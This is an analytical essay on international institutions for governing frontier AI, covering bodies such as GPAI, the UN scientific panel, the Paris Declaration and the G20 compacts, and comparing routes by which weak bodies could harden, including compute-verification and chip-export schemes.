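The Global Partnership on AI shows that an AI body can weaken for ordinary reasons. Canada and France proposed it as an International Panel on AI, modeled on the IPCC. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the other G7 members supported the idea except for the United States, which joined only in 2020, partly to shape the body and build a coalition to isolate China. The founders changed the name because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel.

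Two centers, in Montreal and Paris, ran the expert work. The other members felt that Canada and France were in control, and they could hardly help pay for the centers, because governments find it nearly impossible to fund another government's institute. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Funding was therefore uncertain, and staff kept leaving. Brookings estimates that a new body of this sort needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, which is a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI.

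The experts and the governments also disagreed about the partnership's purpose. Many experts expected to recommend policy, while governments wanted practical tools for policies they would make themselves. Membership still grew from 15 to 29 countries in four years. In July 2024 the OECD announced that the partnership would merge with its own AI work, forming a combined group of 44 countries.

The Global Partnership on AI has hardened in that it now has the OECD's regular dues and permanent staff behind it, but it is no longer the independent institution that Canada and France wanted. Brookings expected the merged body to be much stronger than its parts, but the merger with the OECD was only two months old at the time, so Brookings was judging the design.

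The OECD also runs the reporting system for the G7's code of conduct, a voluntary list of good practices for developers of advanced AI. The G7 adopted the code in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD opened a framework in which companies answer standard questions about how they find and manage risks, and it publishes the answers. This improved monitoring, since companies previously had nowhere to report, but it is far weaker than the OECD's bribery reviews because the companies report on themselves.

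### The UN panel and the call from Barbados

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments. UN staff support both. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals. It does much the same job as the International AI Safety Report, whose mandate came from a summit, but the panel's mandate comes from the whole UN membership.

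The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement to the meeting, describes it as the first time all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss governing AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The EU also insisted that the panel must be free of outside pressure, which is easier to ensure while the panel's findings have no consequences.

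The panel released its preliminary report at the meeting. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to children and women, and damage to democratic institutions. They also call the UN a leading force in AI governance. They are not neutral, because their organization had proposed an international AI panel to the UN. But the panel has at least kept working, and in November it published a further brief on helping countries build the capacity to test AI systems, including in their own languages.

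Guterres went further on November 23, at a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He asked member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wanted in it:

- shared safety measures, safeguards and standards
- common approaches to testing
- basic transparency requirements
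- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries that could not apply all this alone

He wanted states to finish it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

No government is obliged to respond. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the deadline. In 1990 the G7 leaders, who had far more power, gave themselves two years to finish a forest convention and never got one. The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries.

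Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it had to be a condition of the sale. A small country could write this condition into a contract without waiting for a framework, although it would have little leverage if the company refused.

### One treaty and one proposed organization

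The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the only text here that binds states under international law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but it binds only those that ratify it. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

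Parties to the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention applies fully to public authorities. For private companies, a party may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures", and it need not apply the convention to national security. The ferry ministers' charter scored 1 for obligation because of similarly loose wording. Parties must also report within two years of joining to a conference of all parties, which the Council's permanent staff support. The convention is legally binding, but its duties are fairly soft, and it was not written mainly for frontier models.

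In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a very different kind of organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. It would admit any state, whatever its political values, and focus on spreading access to AI. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the plan with 14 other AI institutions and texts. They scored each from 0 to 5, with one point each for a published charter, permanent staff, its own money, a decision-making process and a clear list of members.

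In June 2026 WAICO scored 1 out of 5. It had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but nobody had settled who would pay or who would decide. The institute network, the G7 process and the UN bodies each scored 3, the Council of Europe convention 4 and the EU's AI law 5. The scores reflect which institutional features a body has more than how strong it is. For example, the Global Partnership on AI scored the same as the convention, although it cannot bind anyone and had already agreed to merge into the OECD.

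Guey and colleagues also measured what each body is for. They rated how much its founding text stresses each of several themes, from 0 to 1, and calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the EU law −2 and the UN bodies 0. Three themes add to the score and two subtract from it, so a text that stressed all five equally would score +1. The UN bodies' 0 therefore means they lean somewhat toward rights and safety. This imbalance in the scoring is too small to explain the contrast between WAICO and the Western bodies. If WAICO opens with many members, developing countries will have another place to conduct AI diplomacy, one that is not built around the risks of frontier models.

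### A body that would verify compliance

Middle-sized powers made the most ambitious proposal of 2026. On September 21 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a call to keep frontier AI under human control. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries backed it (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). By the next day its backers came from 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore.

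They wanted companies to do mandatory testing before releasing models and to give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider creating a body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

Such a body would have more delegated authority and monitoring than anything in the table. But the leaders asked others only to "consider" it and did not commit to founding it themselves. As of September 22, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Without the United States and China, the body would lack the cooperation of the governments that host most of the leading developers.

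Not all of the non-signatories were opposed. Around the same time, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, was discussing AI regulation with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, according to the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Carney has his own proposal, for a "technology stability" body that would help set norms and limits. The leaders and aides interviewed for the article saw the United States as reluctant to deal with the risks of a technology that was driving its economic growth.

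On November 9, France, Japan and Britain joined six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral but not Google or Meta, in a declaration in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands published the text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its provisions vary a lot in how much they require.

| Subject | What the signatories promised | How firm it is |
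|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use | Fairly concrete |
| Evaluation results | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Concrete, but with no deadline |
| Outside evaluation | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Developers can largely decide |
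| Safety standards | Comply strictly with those that national authorities set or recognize | Empty wherever a country has none |
| Serious incidents | Share information, and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | An agreement to keep talking |

The signatories named no staff to carry out these commitments and no reviewer to check them. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The criticism is fair, but the shutdown promise is specific enough that an outsider with access could tell whether a company had kept it.

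Two weeks later Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain market access. This is only his suggestion so far, but if a large market adopted the condition, companies would finally face a consequence for breaking their promises.

### Two G20 presidencies

The United States chairs the G20 in 2026 and Britain chairs it in 2027, and they want almost opposite things from it. Before a ministerial meeting in North Carolina in early September, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create any new institutions for governing AI, according to Stan. The ministers then agreed by consensus on the "Carolina principles" for new technologies. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that the principles favor research,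 commercial use and existing rules for each sector, with new regulation only where a technology raises new questions.

The principles are not binding and come with no staff or monitoring. Stan reasonably points out that national governments may still cite them as a reason not to regulate. But that same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. The G20 therefore already had one body working on an AI risk, under a mandate it had granted for other reasons.

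Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement. On November 30 he announced that Britain would use its presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
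3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could fairly easily become precise rules, such as a deadline for reporting incidents or a minimum level of access for evaluators. The first describes a research problem that nobody has fully solved. The fourth is so broad that it would be hard to say when a government had broken it.

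The British AI Security Institute is supposed to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The compact would then have technical staff from the start, but they would all work for one member, much as Japan's diplomats keep the records of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The British budget added £500 million for a package that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defense, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

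The American position may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because Burnham has so far asked for guardrails and standards, not a new institution. Still, any G20 agreement needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, also mentions pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. The leaders meet in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), so there is no result to report as of December 5.

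### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that the body could launch in late 2026 or early 2027. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, but nobody has said what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

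The companies first wanted a body under federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so the current proposal is weaker than the original. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

The companies' model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. The AI companies would copy the standards and audits without the law behind them, so a company that disliked a standard could leave.

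## Whether each path could be repeated for frontier AI

Most proposals for international AI institutions are modelled on an existing body, such as the IPCC or the International Atomic Energy Agency. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection that grew out of a workshop with experts on several such bodies, recommends asking which functions AI needs rather than which institution is the closest analogy. The paths by which informal bodies hardened need similar scrutiny, because each depended on particular conditions, and frontier AI meets some of those conditions much better than others.

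### Accumulated rulings

GATT rulings could accumulate because members had made tariff promises precise enough to judge, and most expected to bring complaints as well as face them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the WTO's dispute settlement as a reference for AI governance. But governments have made no comparable promises about frontier models, and the WTO's system took 47 years to develop.

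Early cases would most likely come from disagreements over safety certificates. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries partly on whether their national accreditation body has joined a mutual recognition arrangement, under which countries accept each other's certificates. Suppose South Korea accepts Canadian certificates for AI models, then refuses one because the Canadian laboratory never tested whether the model could find security flaws in software. Three independent experts could decide whether the refusal was justified. After a dozen such cases, companies and regulators would have a much better idea of what an adequate test includes, without having to negotiate a definition first.

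However, rulings come after the harm. This is tolerable in trade, because a government can remove a barrier later and the exporter loses only money in the meantime. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the learned numbers needed to run it), others can copy them within hours, and a ruling a year later cannot undo that. There may also be too few cases. Governments filed only 207 GATT complaints in 42 years, even though all of them traded, and only a few countries host frontier developers. Rulings could help make certificates for ordinary AI products more consistent, but they are a poor way to prevent a first disaster.

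### Upgrade in a crisis

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He points to the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He sees AI as a fast-moving problem with no consensus and little willingness to coordinate. His claim about crisis is too strong as a general rule. He mentions the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a case of swift action, and governments created the WTO without a sudden disaster. But the claim fits security institutions fairly well, and the worst risks from frontier AI are security risks.

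Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that it is nearly impossible to build meaningful institutions before the harm occurs, because no major AI power has much reason to agree to terms that the others would accept. The United States can regulate its own developers without foreign help. Verification would expose secrets that the United States and China both want to protect, and smaller powers fear losing access to American chips and models. Leicht expects narrow deals after a shock, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. He wants experts to prepare short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt at "a 2am top-level crisis meeting". The Financial Stability Board's history supports this advice, since the G20 could act within months in 2009 partly because the standards were already written.

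The two largest AI powers have since taken one small step without a crisis. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to establish a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. The Financial Stability Forum gave finance officials that habit for ten years without placing obligations on them, and it proved useful.

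This path requires a crisis that leaves the main governments on the same side, as the one in 2008 did. An AI crisis might divide them. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, Washington might blame Beijing, and the two could struggle to agree on anything, as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement did after Russia invaded Ukraine. The crisis might also be too mild to change anything, or so severe that no later institution could repair the damage. Even if leaders reach a deal, it may be a bad one. Leicht cites as a warning the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators sidelined their experts.

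### Market-access pressure

Basel standards spread because the United States and Britain wanted them to, and few large banks could do without access to New York or London. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes similar pressure for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or models, for meeting minimum standards of oversight. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, so developers would not have to show their secrets to an international inspector.

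Trager and colleagues also suggested that members should lose their own certification if they failed to enforce these bans. Governments ordinarily have to act together to punish a violator, and each is tempted to leave the job to others. Under this rule, the punishment would continue unless they acted together to end it.

How well this works depends on which countries join first. Suppose a country sells $50 billion of AI-related goods abroad each year, keeps 20% of that as profit, and would have to spend $3 billion a year to meet the standard. It would stay out if the certified countries bought 10% of its exports, because losing those sales would cost it only $1 billion in profit, but it would join if they bought 40%, because the loss would then be $4 billion. A few small countries could therefore start the organization, but they would have little influence until a large market joined.

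The best argument for this path is that it may not need a treaty or even a diplomatic agreement. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) proposes that large public buyers, such as the US Department of Defense, require a machine-readable description of any AI software they purchase. Cloud companies would then build support for these descriptions into their services, and free tools would make them cheap to produce. A formal institution would be created only near the end.

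Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won’t Fix AI’s Global Governance Gaps* describes a precedent in car regulation. A UN group on vehicle rules began discussing cybersecurity in 2018 and approved a standard in 2020. Japan and South Korea soon adopted it, although neither belongs to the regional UN commission that hosts the group. By contrast, UN talks on cybersecurity in general began in 1998 and took until 2015 to establish that international law applies online. The talks later split into two rival processes.

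But the United States, which has the most leverage over AI because other countries are afraid of losing its chips and models, does not want to use it this way. In 2026 it has asked the G20 not to create AI institutions, whereas in 1987 its regulators were trying to spread a rule they planned to apply at home. The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can't see whether a car's designers used an uncertified model, and as AI spreads the same question will arise for almost all goods.

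AI also lacks a number like the 8% capital ratio. The closest equivalent is the amount of computing, or compute, used to train a model. Some governments have applied extra scrutiny to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. But compute is only a stand-in for danger, and outsiders would have to trust or inspect the developer to know how much a model used.

### Expert assessment

The IPCC gained authority because governments took part and climate scientists already had a large body of research to assess. For AI, governments have at least created a UN panel and backed a separate report that grew out of the summits.

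Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, included such a panel among four possible institutions, along with ones that would set standards, spread access to AI, and bring researchers together to work on safety. They expected the panel's main obstacles to be politicization and a lack of research on advanced models. LawAI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, reports two related objections. One is that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC. The other is that climate researchers have rich data, whereas people who study digital technology often can't get data from the companies that own it.

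These objections make a strong consensus unlikely in the near term, but an AI panel could still standardize tests, as the IPCC's manuals standardized how countries count emissions. For example, it could describe how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. National laws could refer to the method without the panel ever recommending a policy. Researchers can agree on how to test a model today even if they disagree about how dangerous models will become.

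The larger worry is that agreement on facts may not lead to action. Chesterman points out that governments still struggle to act on climate change even though the science is fairly clear. AI governance could likewise produce excellent reports that everyone accepts, without any requirement to change the models.

### Peer review

The OECD's bribery reviews depended on a duty that every member had accepted and on reviewers who could question people outside the government. The reviewers examined what authorities did rather than every contract a company signed. This is an advantage for AI, because a reviewer could judge whether a national regulator had enough staff, tested models before release and followed up on incidents without seeing a model's weights. Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify countries would combine a kind of peer review with a trade penalty.

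But many countries have little beyond guidelines for reviewers to examine. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that half of the jurisdictions in its sample have no binding AI instrument of their own. France and Germany are in that half because they rely on EU law, while Japan, Switzerland, Chile and South Africa, among others, have no binding law that covers general-purpose AI. The EU and Brazil together account for more than half of the binding provisions in the sample.

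Peer pressure may also be weaker for AI than it was for bribery. Dozens of countries had exporters that might pay bribes, so each reviewing country knew it would be reviewed too. With AI, the reviews that matter most would be of the United States and China, and many of the reviewers would depend on one or the other for models and chips. Under "consensus minus one", either would need the support of only one other country to block a critical report.

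Reviews could still start modestly, with the national institutes that test models letting colleagues from other countries repeat some of their tests and publish any differences in the results. This would show which institutes do careful work, information that any later system of certificates would need, though it would not restrain developers.

### An informal supplier club

Export-control clubs need a small number of suppliers, goods that officials can recognize, and some agreement about which buyers are dangerous. The AI chip industry meets the first two conditions better than the nuclear industry does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. By 2023 the United States, Japan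 and the Netherlands were restricting sales of certain AI chips and chip-making machines to China.

Belfield proposed extending such controls into a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would be registered under a unique ID, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said.

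Two problems make a chip club less promising than the supply chain suggests. First, restricting chips limits who can train a model, but it doesn't control copies of a finished one. Second, the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a dangerous ability that costs $100 million in compute today would cost $1 million in four years, and a small chip order would then be enough. Belfield accepts that his plan is much less attractive if large amounts of compute stop being essential.

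The third problem is political. The Nuclear Suppliers Group worked partly because Washington and Moscow both wanted fewer nuclear states. Current chip controls are aimed at China, which gives it a strong reason to build its own supply chain. A group that included both the United States and China would have to target someone else, most plausibly terrorists and criminals. Even allies would find it hard to agree on a list of what to control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that allied defenders need the same capabilities that justify restrictions, such as finding software flaws automatically. It recommends schemes that keep access open for trusted users like national cybersecurity agencies. Such schemes would need something closer to a list of approved customers than a list of banned goods.

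### How much AI could change during the negotiations

The older bodies took years over each step, and frontier AI may change a lot in that time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double ten times during a three-year negotiation. The table applies this rate to the length of each process, starting with a model that can do one day's work.

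| Process | Time taken | Doublings | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20's London decision to the Financial Stability Board's first charter | 5.8 months | 1.6 | 3 days |
| UN vehicle cybersecurity rule, first talks to approval | About 2 years | 6.7 | About 100 days |
| Bribery recommendation to convention | 3.5 years | 11.7 | About 3,250 days |
| One IPCC physical science report | About 4 years | 13.3 | About 10,000 days |

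At 250 working days a year, 3,250 days is 13 years of work, a large part of a career. Negotiators who began with a recommendation on AI systems that could do one-day tasks would sign a convention on systems that could do 13 years of work alone.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The same arithmetic, applied to the 13 years the Basel Committee took to agree on a capital rule, gives a task that would take longer than the age of the universe. No trend continues like that, and this one has already changed speed. METR (2026) reported in January that task length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, task length would double six times during the bribery negotiations, growing from one day to 64 days. METR also said that the trend depends somewhat on its choice of tasks, and that it had measured how long humans take for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

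The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans, and it never moved by more than 10%. It is harder to say what the tasks represent. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on work inside AI companies. The estimates were 33 times longer than the tasks OpenAI's models completed there at an 80% success rate, and 41 times longer for Google. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about five doublings, or 18 months, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

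Task length is also an imperfect measure of danger. A model could become much better at accounting without becoming more dangerous, or gain one dangerous ability in a single release.

The time needed to revise a rule may matter more than the time needed to found a body. Ho and colleagues expected any organization that set AI standards to have trouble keeping up. If experts could update the required tests every six months, models would go through fewer than two doublings between updates, even at the faster rate. But if dozens of parliaments had to ratify each update, the tests would be out of date before they took effect.

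### Companies, rivals and inspectors

Belfield thinks international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the largest companies, far fewer than bank supervisors watch. But each of these companies matters more to its home government than a typical bank does, and governments depend on them for technical knowledge. The Basel Committee depended on big banks in a similar way when it wrote Basel II, and the resulting rules favored them. Chesterman stresses that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about AI, including what to build, how quickly and when to release it. At the UN's 2024 summit on the future, governments committed themselves to making their digital laws consistent with human rights law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

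States can still overrule companies when they want to, as American chip controls show. But Chesterman also uses these controls to show how quickly a government can change course. In January 2025 the Biden administration added controls on the weights of some advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on chips.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes inspections more necessary but harder to accept. Some methods are meant to limit what an inspector learns. Belfield describes one in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip busy with an unreported training run may not answer in time, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. Suppose a company uses 1,000 of its 20,000 chips, or 5%, for a secret training run, and the auditor challenges 100.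 The chance that none of those 100 is part of the secret run is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the auditor would almost certainly notice. But the method works only for chips the auditor knows about, so a government that wanted to cheat would keep its secret chips somewhere else.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates domestic measures, such as requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities, as usable now and ranks treaty verification last. Leicht doubts that technical progress will be enough. He thinks researchers have made verification more feasible, but not trustworthy to two governments that suspect each other of spying. The failed biological weapons protocol supports his view, because American officials rejected inspections partly to protect secrets.

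The risk of irreversible harm is the largest difference from the older cases. The GATT, the IPCC and the bribery group all improved by making mistakes and fixing them. If one failure with AI could kill millions of people or leave a dangerous system beyond anyone's control, a body that learns mainly from failures may not learn enough in time to prevent it.

### Small steps or a founding treaty

States can harden a weak body in stages or write a strong treaty at the start, and each approach handles these differences in its own way.

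| | Building in stages | A founding treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Can start with the willing ones, while the others stay free | Can reach all of them, if their home governments ratify |
| US-China rivalry | Can start without one side, but may produce two camps | Needs both sides, or it covers only part of the danger |
| Weak checks | Inspectors gain experience, but depend on permission | Inspectors have a legal right to enter, but their methods may age quickly |
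| Irreversible harm | Protection may arrive too late | Protection comes earlier, but only if the talks succeed |

Belfield's proposal is the most detailed plan for building institutions in stages. National institutes would first evaluate models, then form a network, agree on safeguards at the AI summits, begin monitoring and finally try out inspections. He wrote it in September 2024, when the summits still seemed promising. Since the summits changed their focus, the plan has stalled around its second stage, the network of institutes. Belfield expected the new structures to create their own pressure to close loopholes. That looks optimistic, since most informal bodies have never gained a treaty or a secretariat, and a few, like the UN Forum on Forests, may take pressure off governments.

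Klein and Patrick (2024) make a different case for gradual building in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*. They expect many overlapping bodies, because no single one could handle everything from scientific assessment to military uses, and because governments can start with non-binding norms where a treaty isn't feasible. They admit that such a patchwork leaves gaps and lets dissatisfied countries set up rival bodies, a particular risk between the United States and China. The patchwork also leaves many countries out. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members were party to all seven main AI initiatives, and that a hundred other countries had joined none.

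The Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, is the usual warning about founding treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If the same holds for AI, an American proposal will fail while the United States is ahead, and a Chinese one will fail for similar reasons. But Hatz also describes how the shock of the atomic bomb briefly led serious people to consider plans that would normally have seemed naive. A treaty that has no chance in 2026 could therefore have one later, which is a reason to draft it.

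Treaty talks also suffer when governments change their minds about what the problem is. Leicht points out that the EU's AI law began as a technical measure and nearly failed once AI became important to heads of government, who distrusted compromises made by junior officials. If talks started with deepfakes and ended with cyberweapons, negotiators would have to reopen most of what they had agreed. Building in stages has an advantage here because governments can drop an outdated guideline much more easily than an outdated treaty, although they can drop a good guideline just as easily.

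Gradual building seems much more likely to happen, but a treaty seems better suited to the worst risks. The two can be combined to some extent. The UN group approved its vehicle cybersecurity rule in two years largely because a 1958 treaty lets governments add technical rules without negotiating a new agreement each time. An AI treaty could likewise contain a few lasting duties, such as reporting serious incidents and declaring large stocks of chips, and leave the tests to annexes that experts revise. The United States and China could try out incident reporting before signing anything, through the channel they agreed on in September, once they decide who will answer it.
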